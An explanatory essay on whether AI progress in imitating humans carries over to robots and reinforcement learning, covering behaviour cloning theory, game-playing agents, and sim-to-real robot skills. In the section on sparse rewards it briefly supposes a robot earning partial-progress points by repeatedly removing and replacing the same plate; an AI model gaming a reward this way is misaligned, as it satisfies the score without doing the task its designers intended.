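# Whether AI progress in imitating humans carries over to robots and reinforcement learning

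## Learning from human examples and learning by trial and error

In imitation learning, engineers train a model to reproduce what people did in recorded examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to get more reward. Language and image models learned mainly from human-made data, which the internet had in enormous quantities. Game-playing agents and robots had no comparable supply of examples to copy and relied more on trial and error. They improved more slowly, or only in narrow settings.

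Most forecasts about AI and the economy rest on an assumption, often unstated, about whether fast progress in text and images predicts fast progress in games and physical work. For example, one popular measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. This measure is based mostly on work done at a computer, so forecasters who extend its trend to cleaning or plumbing are assuming that progress carries over. Those who cite Moravec's paradox, the old observation that what comes easily to people is often hard for machines, assume it doesn't. The training method also matters to forecasts of software. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin connects that year's swing in expectations with hopes for reinforcement learning in domains where answers are easy to check.

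For physical work, the event to forecast is the arrival of capable robots, meaning robots that do most ordinary manual tasks in unfamiliar homes and workplaces at useful speed and reliability. This excludes a factory arm that repeats one weld, a machine that tidies only the kitchen it trained in, and one that takes an hour to clear a table. "Useful" is vague, and reasonable people will set the threshold differently. People also disagree about what is holding robots back. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* leans towards robots' cognitive capabilities as the bigger bottleneck, but grants that their hands may lack the necessary dexterity or sense of touch. Better AI could make existing robots much more useful if the speaker is right, but it would help less if hands are the problem.

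### Copying the next word and the next movement

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token the human writer chose. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists mostly of repeating this over a vast body of text. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats pretraining as imitation learning in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text.

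Now take a robot arm and a dishwasher. A person controls the arm remotely, which roboticists call teleoperation, and loads the machine fifty times. At every moment the computer stores what the cameras saw and which command the person sent. Behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation learning for action, trains a model to predict the command from the images. The resulting rule for choosing actions is a policy, usually written π. In the notation of Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, training looks for the policy that maximises

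sum of log π(action | observation)

over all the recorded pairs. Replace "action" with "next token" and "observation" with "text so far", and this is the objective for next-word prediction.

The two policies therefore share their mathematics, but the environments they act in are less alike. When a language model picks a token, the text grows by exactly that token, whereas a plate may still slip out of a robot's gripper after the policy commands it to close.

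Behaviour cloning can work with very little data. Around 1990, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained a small network called ALVINN to steer a modified Chevrolet van. The network took in an image of 30 by 32 pixels and produced a steering direction. After training on about five minutes of human driving at roughly 4 miles per hour, it could drive the training road, and parts of the road it had never encountered, at up to 20 miles per hour. The skill was narrow, and Pomerleau found it more efficient to train separate networks for one-lane and two-lane roads.

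### Learning from a score

RL sets up the dishwasher task without a demonstrator. The state is where the plates, racks and arm are at a given moment. An action is a motor command, and the policy again maps what the robot observes to what it does. An episode is one attempt, from full sink to closed door. The reward might be 1 if every dish ends up in a rack unbroken, and 0 otherwise. *Sample Efficiency in Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the standard problem as finding the policy with the highest total reward over the task, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less.

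Training starts with a policy that acts more or less at random. The robot makes an attempt and receives a score, and the algorithm makes the actions that preceded high scores more likely. Some randomness has to remain, because a robot that always repeats its best attempt so far will never find a better one. This search is called exploration, and it uses most of the resources that RL requires.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give two reasons why engineers often prefer imitation. Showing a robot how to grasp something is easy, while writing a reward that produces the grasp can be hard. Imitation also removes the need for exploration, so in practice it tends to need less data and train more stably. However, imitation aims only to match the demonstrator, whereas a robot trained by RL could in principle discover a way of stacking bowls that nobody has shown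 it.

### What one mistake costs an imitator

Pomerleau immediately encountered the main weakness of behaviour cloning, which is compounding error. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording contains no examples of getting back from the edge. Once the van drifts a little, the network receives images unlike those it trained on and steers worse, so the van drifts further. To address this, Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image in software to make 14 extra views, as if the van were out of position, and paired each view with the steering that would bring it back.

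*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that an imitator's total penalty over a task can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as eT², where e is the probability per step that the imitator departs from the demonstrator's choice, T is the number of steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. If each error added a penalty of 1 and did not affect later steps, the excess would be eT.

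If e is 0.001 and the task takes T = 100 steps, the expected excess without compounding is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, or one wasted step in every ten attempts. In the worst case it is 0.001 × 100² = 10, or ten wasted steps in every attempt. For a 1,000-step task, the expected excess is 1 without compounding and 1,000 in the worst case, which is complete failure because every step is wasted.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square comes from. If the chance of error is e at every step, the probability that the first error comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1). If the imitator never recovers, it loses that step and every later one, which is T − t + 1 steps. In the example, this averages about 4.9 lost steps per attempt, even though more than 90% of attempts contain no error. The average reaches the full 10 only if the errors all come at the first step. This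 is possible because e is an average over the steps, so an e of 0.001 could mean a 10% chance of error on the first step and none afterwards, in which case one attempt in ten loses all 100 steps.

The bound depends on several assumptions. The error rate e applies only to situations that the demonstrator got into, and there is no limit on how badly the imitator does elsewhere. In the worst case, the imitator cannot recover from a mistake. It also gets no further help after the recordings end. Kitchen tasks are often more forgiving, since a plate set down crooked can usually still be straightened.

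Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed the case where the demonstrator could recover from the imitator's mistakes. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, the excess cost is at most uTe, where e is now the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches. If a competent person needs three extra steps to recover from fumbling a plate, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.3. Their algorithm, DAgger, is a way of getting a low error rate in those situations. Engineers let the imitator act, ask the demonstrator for the right action in each situation it reached, add the answers to the data and train again. For a dishwashing robot, someone has to label the right actions throughout its failed attempts, which is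 tedious but feasible.

Compounding error affects language models too, as Wulfmeier and colleagues note, because a model's own output becomes its next input and can carry it away from anything in its training data. Later theory does distinguish robots from language models, by the kind of action each takes. Foster and colleagues studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic objective given above. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to T, rather than T² as in the older analysis, when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner uses one policy throughout. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that such guarantees rely on matching the demonstrator's choice exactly. A model can match a token exactly, but a joint command is a continuous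 quantity, so a learned one will always be slightly off. They proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can then make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves.

Robots may still be able to avoid this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues show that sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent it, and their simulations suggest that more complex policies also help. Another option is to convert the continuous commands into discrete tokens. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, found that the error this conversion introduces grows only polynomially with task length if the physical system is stable and the policy is smooth in a certain probabilistic sense.

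The most common remedy is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short run of commands and the robot carries out several before using a new image. Lazzati and colleagues tested it on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Policies that chose one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, and chunked policies in 89.2%. Policies that chose one action at a time from a slightly out-of-date image did better still, at 94.0%. Compounding error partly explains this, since an older image shows a situation in which fewer mistakes have accumulated. Human habit also contributes, because people pause before they pull a drawer open, and the current image alone doesn't show how long the pause has lasted.

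*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports similar evidence. In its experiments, compounding error significantly affected the best length for a run of commands only with the smallest amount of data, 100 demonstrations. So eT² explains well why naive imitation fails, but it is a poor predictor of how often a well-trained robot will fail.

### Why trial and error needs so much experience

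Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. ALVINN was highly sample-efficient because it needed only five minutes of driving. RL usually needs far more experience, and some invented but plausible numbers for the dishwasher show why.

Suppose loading the dishwasher successfully depends on ten decisions, and an untrained policy gets each one right a quarter of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is one in 4¹⁰, so the robot needs about a million attempts, on average, to earn its first reward. At three minutes per attempt, that takes six years of continuous operation, and someone has to put the dishes back in the sink after each attempt. Every attempt before the first success scores 0, so the scores give the algorithm no basis for ranking one failure above another.

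The reward also carries little information when it does arrive. A three-minute demonstration at ten commands per second gives an imitator 1,800 examples of what to do. A three-minute RL attempt gives one number, and the algorithm has to work out which of the 1,800 commands contributed to it. If the reward depends on whether the dishes came out clean, a two-hour wash cycle limits one machine to at most twelve rewards a day.

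Engineers can make rewards more frequent by giving points for partial progress, such as one point for each plate placed in the rack. This helps, but the robot can then earn points by repeatedly taking out the same plate and putting it back. The other remedy is to start with imitation. A policy that has copied people well enough to succeed one time in five gets its first reward after about five attempts. RL can then improve a partly learned skill in the situations the robot actually gets into, including after its own mistakes, where pure imitation is weakest.

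### Three things that "carries over" can mean

People who claim that progress in language models carries over to robots may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for the others.

**Knowledge transfer** is the claim that what a model learned from text and images is useful for controlling a body. A model trained on millions of kitchen photographs and household manuals has some representation of racks and wine glasses before it is trained on any robot data. If that helps, a robot controller built on the model should need fewer demonstrations of loading a dishwasher than one built from scratch. A clean way to test this is to train both controllers on the same robot data and compare how well they perform.

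**Method transfer** is the claim that robots can be trained the way language models were, by imitating people on a very large scale and then improving the result with RL. The robot model could start from scratch, without any text in its training data. The method needs many examples and a usable reward, and both are scarce in the physical world. People produce text in the course of ordinary life, but they don't record their motor commands. A program can check a piece of code in seconds, while checking a loaded dishwasher takes a camera and some judgement about what counts as loaded.

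**Tool use** is the claim that a trained model can help a robot without becoming its controller. The model might write the control program, design the reward or the simulator used to train a smaller policy, or use camera images to choose the next instruction for a separate controller. A better language model could then improve a robot soon after the model's release, without new demonstrations, within the limits of the hardware and the low-level controller.

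Robot forecasts depend on different things under the three claims. Under knowledge transfer, robots should improve as general models do, given some robot data to adapt those models. Under method transfer, the pace depends on how fast companies can collect demonstrations and run robots in practice. Under tool use, it depends largely on how well models program and plan. A robot might load a dishwasher because a language model wrote good code for it, but that wouldn't be evidence that the model had learned anything about how a wet plate slips.

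## Game-playing agents and the experience they needed, 2013–2019

A video game removes most of the obstacles that make trial and error slow for a dishwashing robot. The program keeps score, a new attempt starts instantly, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Between 2013 and 2019, the AI laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI used these advantages to train agents that beat strong players at one game after another, and many researchers came to see reinforcement learning as the main way to reach general AI.

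RL already had one famous success in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s that reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. But Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) write in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that early attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Many people concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice make a program explore.

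### Atari games from the screen alone

Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind built an agent called DQN (deep Q-network) to play seven Atari games of the 1980s. It observed the last four sampled screens as greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. The researchers gave it a reward of +1 for any gain in score and −1 for any loss, whatever its size, so that the same settings would work in every game.

DQN's network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards

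r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99, the last move earned 1 point, and the network's best estimate for the next situation is 10. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so if the network had predicted 8, training raises the prediction.

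At first DQN pressed buttons at random, and over the first million frames the share of random presses fell to 10%. It kept its most recent million frames in memory and trained on random samples from them, so one experience could contribute to many updates. Performance deteriorated severely without this memory, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

After 10 million frames of training, DQN beat earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. A larger version in 2015 played 49 games at a level comparable to a professional games tester's. It needed much more training, which *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) puts at 200 million frames per game, or about 5.2 years of play for all 49.

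### AlphaGo starts from human games

In Go, an agent receives a single reward at the end of the game, based on whether it won or lost. DeepMind's AlphaGo used imitation to get through the early stage of training, when this reward gives an agent little to learn from. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict human experts' moves from the board positions in their games. RL then improved the network through games against versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate who was winning, and during a match a search program used both networks to look ahead.

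RealKM's *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* quotes a post in which Google wrote that AlphaGo's networks had played thousands of games against each other, because the goal was to beat the best players, "not just mimic them". AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0. According to *Mastering the game of Go*, people had thought this feat was at least a decade away. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the world champion, Lee Sedol.

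### How self-play works

In its simplest form, self-play has four steps:

1. The network starts with random settings, so it plays random legal moves.
2. The same network plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules decide who won.
3. Training makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely.
4. The updated network plays itself again, so the opponent has improved exactly as much as the player.

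Two Go players moving at random produce a winner in their first game, whereas the dishwashing robot failed a million times. In self-play, the opponent also stays about as strong as the learner, which matters because a result is most informative when both sides are equally likely to win. A game between equals yields 1 bit of information, while a game that the learner has a 1% chance of winning yields 0.08 bits on average. No human coach could provide millions of evenly matched games, with the level rising a little after each batch.

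Self-play can also get stuck in a cycle. If strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, an agent that trains only against its latest version may keep relearning the same three strategies. Developers therefore keep older versions as opponents.

### AlphaZero drops the human games

AlphaGo's successors, AlphaGo Zero and then AlphaZero, started from random play and used no human games. AlphaZero learned from a search as well as from results. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a predicted result v. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that it has seldom tried, that have a high p, and that have led to good positions so far. The share of simulations that tried each move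 gives a second set of probabilities, π.

Suppose the network gives a bishop sacrifice a 5% chance, but the simulations keep going well and 60% of them end up trying it. Training then moves the network's 5% towards 60%. For each position, training minimises

(z − v)² − sum of π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights, where z is the final result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from the minus sign, the second term is the behaviour cloning objective, with the program's own search as the demonstrator. AlphaZero was still imitating, but its demonstrator improved along with it.

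With 5,000 specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. In Go, it took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. Silver and colleagues tested it against programs because chess programs had been stronger than any person for two decades. In 100 games against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The 12 openings most popular among human players all appeared frequently in its self-play, although it had never seen a human game.

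Three features of board games made human data unnecessary. The rules are exact, so a program can work out the consequences of any move without error. Simulating a move takes little enough computation to repeat billions of times. The rules also determine the result of every game, so nobody has to judge it. A robot planning ten steps ahead has to predict physical events, such as how a wet glass will slide, and its search will be only as good as those predictions.

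### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five, in which each player controls a character and sees only part of the map. OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, made roughly 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave it about 16,000 numbers describing the visible game at each step. They used these instead of pixels partly because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed.

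OpenAI Five started from random settings and trained without any human games. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The team used its own knowledge of the game to add reward points for things like collecting resources, and hand-written rules decided which items to buy. Without such points, an earlier one-against-one agent that OpenAI (2018) rewarded only for winning trained about ten times more slowly and reached semi-professional level, below OpenAI's best version.

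OpenAI Five was out of The International, the Dota 2 world championship, after two matches in August 2018, The Outline reported. OpenAI then increased the agent's total training compute eightfold, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. It went on to win 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned; without them, it is 99.0%.

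DeepMind took a different approach to StarCraft II, a war game in which each player directs hundreds of units. Its agent, AlphaStar, had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. It received a list of visible units through a camera-like view and could take at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues began with behaviour cloning on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The resulting agents ranked above 84% of human players before any RL.

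AlphaStar then trained for 44 days in a league of agents that played one another. The reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and agents sometimes received extra rewards for following a strategy sampled from human games. Training also penalized them for departing from the policy learned by imitation. Some agents in the league trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. In January 2019 an earlier version beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, according to Packt Hub. The final version played anonymously on the official server and ranked above 99.8% of players.

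Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the human data contributed, using shorter training runs on a single map. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. RL without human data reached 149. Imitation alone reached 936, and continuing from there with RL but no further human data raised the score to 1,020. The full method, which also kept the agent close to human strategies during RL, reached 1,540.

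Their explanation is that a player who has learned to fight with ground troops will at first do worse with aircraft. Random exploration is very unlikely to hit on the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well, while human recordings contain plenty of examples. OpenAI Five is a partial counterexample because it learned a game of similar complexity without recordings, but it had a more detailed reward and far more practice.

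### How much practice the agents had

OpenAI (2019) put OpenAI Five's total at about 45,000 years of play. Vinyals and colleagues give no total for AlphaStar, but their training speeds give an estimate of about 1,100 years per agent over 44 days. Each agent processed about 50,000 steps per second and used each recorded step twice, so it needed 25,000 new steps per second, each covering an average of 0.37 seconds of play. The league trained 12 agents at once.

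For comparison, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that a person needs up to 20,000 hours to become a professional at Dota 2, as PCGamesInsider.biz reported. The table uses this figure for all three video-game agents and counts a year as 8,766 hours.

| Agent | Play in training | Hours | Divided by 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, one Atari game | 200 million frames ÷ 60 per second | 926 | 0.05 |
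| AlphaStar, one agent | 1,100 years × 8,766 | 9.6 million | 480 |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years × 8,766 | 394 million | 19,700 |

The Atari row makes DQN look more efficient than it was, because people don't need 20,000 hours to get good at Breakout. Its 926 hours equal 23 weeks of full-time work on one simple game. The OpenAI Five row probably overstates how much play the task required. The developers kept changing the agent during training, and when they trained a new one from scratch with the final design, it used about a fifth of the resources and beat the old one in over 98% of games. If the amount of play fell in the same proportion, the new agent would have needed 9,000 years, or almost 4,000 professional careers.

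For each game it learned, AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 billion positions, some of them probably repeats. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 30 years, at 80 moves per game, would see about 8.8 million positions, so AlphaZero trained on more than 300 times as many.

One robot would need 1,100 years to collect as much experience as AlphaStar in real time. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need just over a year if none broke down, and 45 years to match OpenAI Five.

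### What the agents could not do

DQN and its early successors did poorly in games where rewards were rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a labyrinth and must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got substantially better results on this game and another hard one, Private Eye, by starting training attempts from points that human players had reached. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman* (November 2019) still described Montezuma's Revenge as unsolved by general algorithms. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across a set of 57 Atari games to 2020, with an agent that used a higher-level controller to manage its learning in the different games.

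Agents also had trouble with small changes to a game, though the evidence is mostly indirect because developers tended to retrain their agents or avoid the change. OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent beat other programs in March 2017 but played poorly against people. It began to beat them after OpenAI randomly varied the units' speed and health during training. The 2019 agent supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. When OpenAI trained an agent with 25, it reached about the 95th percentile of players after several weeks, still short of professional level. When the makers of StarCraft II changed the set of maps shortly before AlphaStar's evaluation, DeepMind played only on the four old maps that remained instead of retraining the agent.

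The agents could adapt to some changes. OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, yet it could play alongside people without further training. Its developers also preserved its skills through more than twenty changes to the game and the network, training it further after each one. They estimated that starting over every time would have taken 40 months instead of 10.

None of this produced skill in a second game. DeepMind trained DQN afresh on each Atari game, and it trained separate copies of AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go. The learning method was general, though, since the same code and nearly the same settings worked for many games. In the terms used for robots above, the games provided strong evidence for method transfer and almost none for knowledge transfer.

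### What researchers expected from RL

OpenAI's researchers began the Dota 2 project expecting to need new ideas for planning over long periods, but found that an existing algorithm was enough at sufficient scale, which made them optimistic. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that it hoped systems that could solve complex video games would be "highly general", and that it would ultimately judge the project by its use in real-world tasks. Brockman told Quartz, "As long as the AI can explore, it will learn, given enough time."

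DeepMind (2019) also expected the methods behind AlphaStar to apply to many other domains. Vinyals and colleagues said that personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics resemble StarCraft because they all require quick decisions on incomplete information.

These statements often came with conditions. Brockman saw no barrier where developers can simulate the problem on a large enough scale. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that the amount of experience required could be impractical outside a game or simulation, and it named learning from less experience as a next challenge for RL. It had, however, already trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block. Berner and colleagues were the most specific, hypothesising that their methods could solve any continuous, zero-sum contest between two teams that developers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Loading a dishwasher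 doesn't fit that description, because it isn't a contest and no one had a simulator of wet dishes nearly as exact as the rules of Go.

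## Skills learned in simulation and moved to real robots, 2018–2026

Robots can learn useful skills in a simulator that is less exact than the rules of Go. Since 2018, researchers have trained policies mainly in approximate simulations and then run them on physical hands, legs, drones and table-tennis arms, a process called sim-to-real transfer. Some of these robots can compete with professional athletes, and most learned with little or no human data, so RL isn't slow at every physical skill. It has done best where engineers can simulate the relevant physics and easily score the result. Walking and flying meet these conditions much better than handling objects does.

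### Making a policy work outside the simulator

Suppose engineers give a simulated cube a single value for friction and train a robot hand to turn it. The policy will learn to grip just hard enough for that value, and the hand may drop a real cube that is slightly more slippery. The standard remedy is domain randomisation:

1. Engineers build a physics model of the robot and the object, with settings for friction, mass, size, lighting, the delay before a motor responds, and so on.
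2. At the start of each simulated attempt, the program draws a new value for each setting from a range around the engineers' best estimate.
3. RL trains one policy on all these variants, so the policy scores well only if it works across the whole range.
4. Engineers copy the finished policy to the real robot, usually without any further training.

The engineers then don't need to know the real cube's friction exactly, as long as the cube behaves roughly like one of the simulated variants.

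Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used this method at OpenAI to make a five-fingered robot hand turn a block to a requested orientation. They used no human demonstrations and trained with the same system as OpenAI Five. The team moved on to a Rubik's cube in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). Randomisation made a large difference in one of their tests, in which they trained a network on simulated images to estimate the cube's orientation. Without random variation in lighting, materials and camera position, the network's average error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With variation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

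### The Rubik's cube hand

The hand had 20 motor-driven joints. An ordinary solver program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the moves. Each move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top. The policy was rewarded for getting closer to the current goal, received 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 points for dropping the cube.

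The team had spent months tuning the random ranges by hand for the block, but they automated the process for the cube. Training began in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand. The program then repeatedly set one property to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if average performance was above a threshold and narrowed it if performance was below a second, lower threshold. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

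Akkaya and colleagues compared the two approaches on the older block task by counting how many goals in a row the hand reached before it failed, up to 50. Each real-world figure is the average of ten trials.

| Random ranges | Training | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic | 15 hours | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic | 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic | 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
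| Automatic | Longer, on more computers | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Two policies that each trained for 14 days did about equally well in simulation, but on a real robot hand one reached five times as many goals as the other. A high score in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that a skill will transfer to a real robot.

The policy also had a memory, which let it adjust to the cube it was holding. In 10,000 simulated trials, its time per flip eventually fell to about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds less than its first flip took. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down and then sped up again. They could also determine the cube's size from the memory with over 80% accuracy, although they had never trained the policy to store it. The policy still managed several moves on the real hand when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied some of its fingers together.

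Training for the Rubik's cube took several months on 920 machines and 64 graphics processors, and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, less than a third of what OpenAI Five used. The team tested the best policy ten times on one scramble, which required 26 face turns and 17 flips. The hand finished twice and got at least halfway in six attempts, which is equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 face turns. No scramble needs more than 26 face turns, and almost all need fewer, so the success rate on an ordinary scramble was probably between 20% and 60%. However, two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 56% on the tested scramble.

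Those results also depended on a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face. Using cameras alone, the hand got halfway twice and never finished.

The hand's 20% success rate on the full sequence of 43 moves understates its skill at individual moves. If every move were equally likely to fail, that rate would imply about 96% success per move, and completing the sequence 90% of the time would require 99.8%. Failures weren't evenly spread, however, since the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in an attempt or after getting stuck on a turn.

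Parts of the robot hand also broke with use, so the team enlarged a pulley in the wrist, which made its tendon last more than three times as long, and upgraded the tensioners on the finger tendons, which then lasted five to ten times as long. They set a force limit for each motor by trial and error to prevent damage. When the team ran the 2018 block policy on the modified hand, its average fell from 18.8 goals in a row to 4.0.

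### Walking over ground that nobody simulated

Legged robots produced much more reliable results. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich. The controller used only joint sensors and a device that measures the body's motion, with no cameras.

RL alone failed to teach this controller to walk on rough terrain in a reasonable time. The researchers therefore used RL to train a "teacher" policy that had access to the exact shape of the simulated ground and the robot's contact with it. They then trained a "student" policy to copy the teacher using only the sensors available on the real robot. This second stage is imitation learning with another program as the demonstrator, much as AlphaZero learned from its own search. A terrain generator kept the ground moderately difficult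 by making it harder as the policy improved.

All the simulated terrain was rigid, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water without retuning. In forest tests, it never failed with the learned controller but often failed with an established hand-designed one. On moss, it averaged 0.45 metres per second with the learned controller and 0.20 with the hand-designed one. Two ANYmal robots then completed four 60-minute missions without a fall in an underground search contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In another test, the robot climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying 10 kg, almost a quarter of its own weight and a load it had never carried in simulation.

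Lee and colleagues conclude that it may not be necessary to simulate all the variety of the physical world. If a robot can react to its foot slipping or catching on something, it may not need to have encountered the particular mud or root that caused it.

More recent work suggests that even walking skills still need care to transfer to real robots. *LoComposition* (2026) compared two policies on a Unitree Go2, a small commercial quadruped. One had also been trained to save energy. The other handled harder terrain in simulation but failed all five attempts at a real course with platforms of 10 and 20 cm and a downward ramp. Delay is one likely reason. When the researchers added a 20-millisecond control delay to the simulator, the speed error of the policy trained without the energy goal nearly tripled, while the energy-saving policy's rose by about a third.

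### Drone racing and table tennis

In drone racing, pilots steer through a course of gates using video from the drone's own camera. *AlphaPilot* describes an entry in an autonomous racing contest launched in 2019 and states that autonomous drones were still far from human performance in speed, versatility and robustness. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a system called Swift with RL in simulation, combined with data from the physical world. Swift had to estimate its speed and position from onboard sensors while flying at its physical limits. It raced three human champions, two of them world champions of international leagues, and won several races against each.

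Table tennis adds an opponent and a moment of contact that is hard to simulate. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot, an industrial arm on rails, that won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never faced. It beat every beginner, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players, and lost every match against the most advanced.

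The robot had 17 small networks for different strokes, and a separate program chose one each time the opponent hit the ball. The researchers trained the networks with an evolutionary method, which makes random changes to a network's settings and moves towards the versions that score better. More common RL algorithms had produced jerkier movements. Each basic network trained for about 2.4 billion simulated steps. If each step corresponds to one of the 50 commands the real robot receives per second, that is about a year and a half of play, compared with 13,000 years for the Rubik's cube. Each attempt covered a single incoming ball, so the network received a score within moments of the swing.

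The team recorded 40 minutes of people playing table tennis against each other and extracted the position, speed and spin of each ball. The robot used these as starting points for practice in simulation, but it never copied how people swung. It then played people, the team added the new balls to the collection, and training resumed. After seven rounds with more than 50 opponents, the collection had grown from 2,600 rally balls to 14,200, and the robot's performance was still improving.

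Sony's table tennis robot Ace has the strongest results so far. In April 2025 it played five elite amateurs and two professionals from the Japanese league under official rules with licensed umpires, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*. It won three of its five matches against the amateurs and lost both to the professionals. It won 7 of 13 games against the amateurs and 1 of 7 against the professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. In December 2025 an improved Ace beat three of four new opponents, including one of two professionals. Sony also reported a win against professionals in March 2026, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). Sony reported these later wins itself, and they weren't in the published study.

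Ace learned by RL, but it sees the ball better than any human player. It uses nine cameras around the court to locate the ball and three other camera systems to measure spin, according to Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players*. Sony tried to limit Ace's other advantages. Michael Spranger, president of Sony AI, told the Associated Press that the company kept the arm's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's (*A robot is beating human pros at table tennis*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He said a machine could easily become superhuman just by hitting the ball too fast for anyone to return.

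### Humanoids and recorded movement

Humanoid robots have improved quickly at sport. In September 2025, a humanoid called HITTER sustained a 106-stroke rally with a person, as Alvy reported in *Un robot humanoide que juega al tenis de mesa bastante decentemente* (2025). In April 2026, a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing faster than the human world record, according to the Los Angeles Times. The race is weaker evidence about learning than the table tennis rally, because a long run on a known course depends heavily on motors and batteries.

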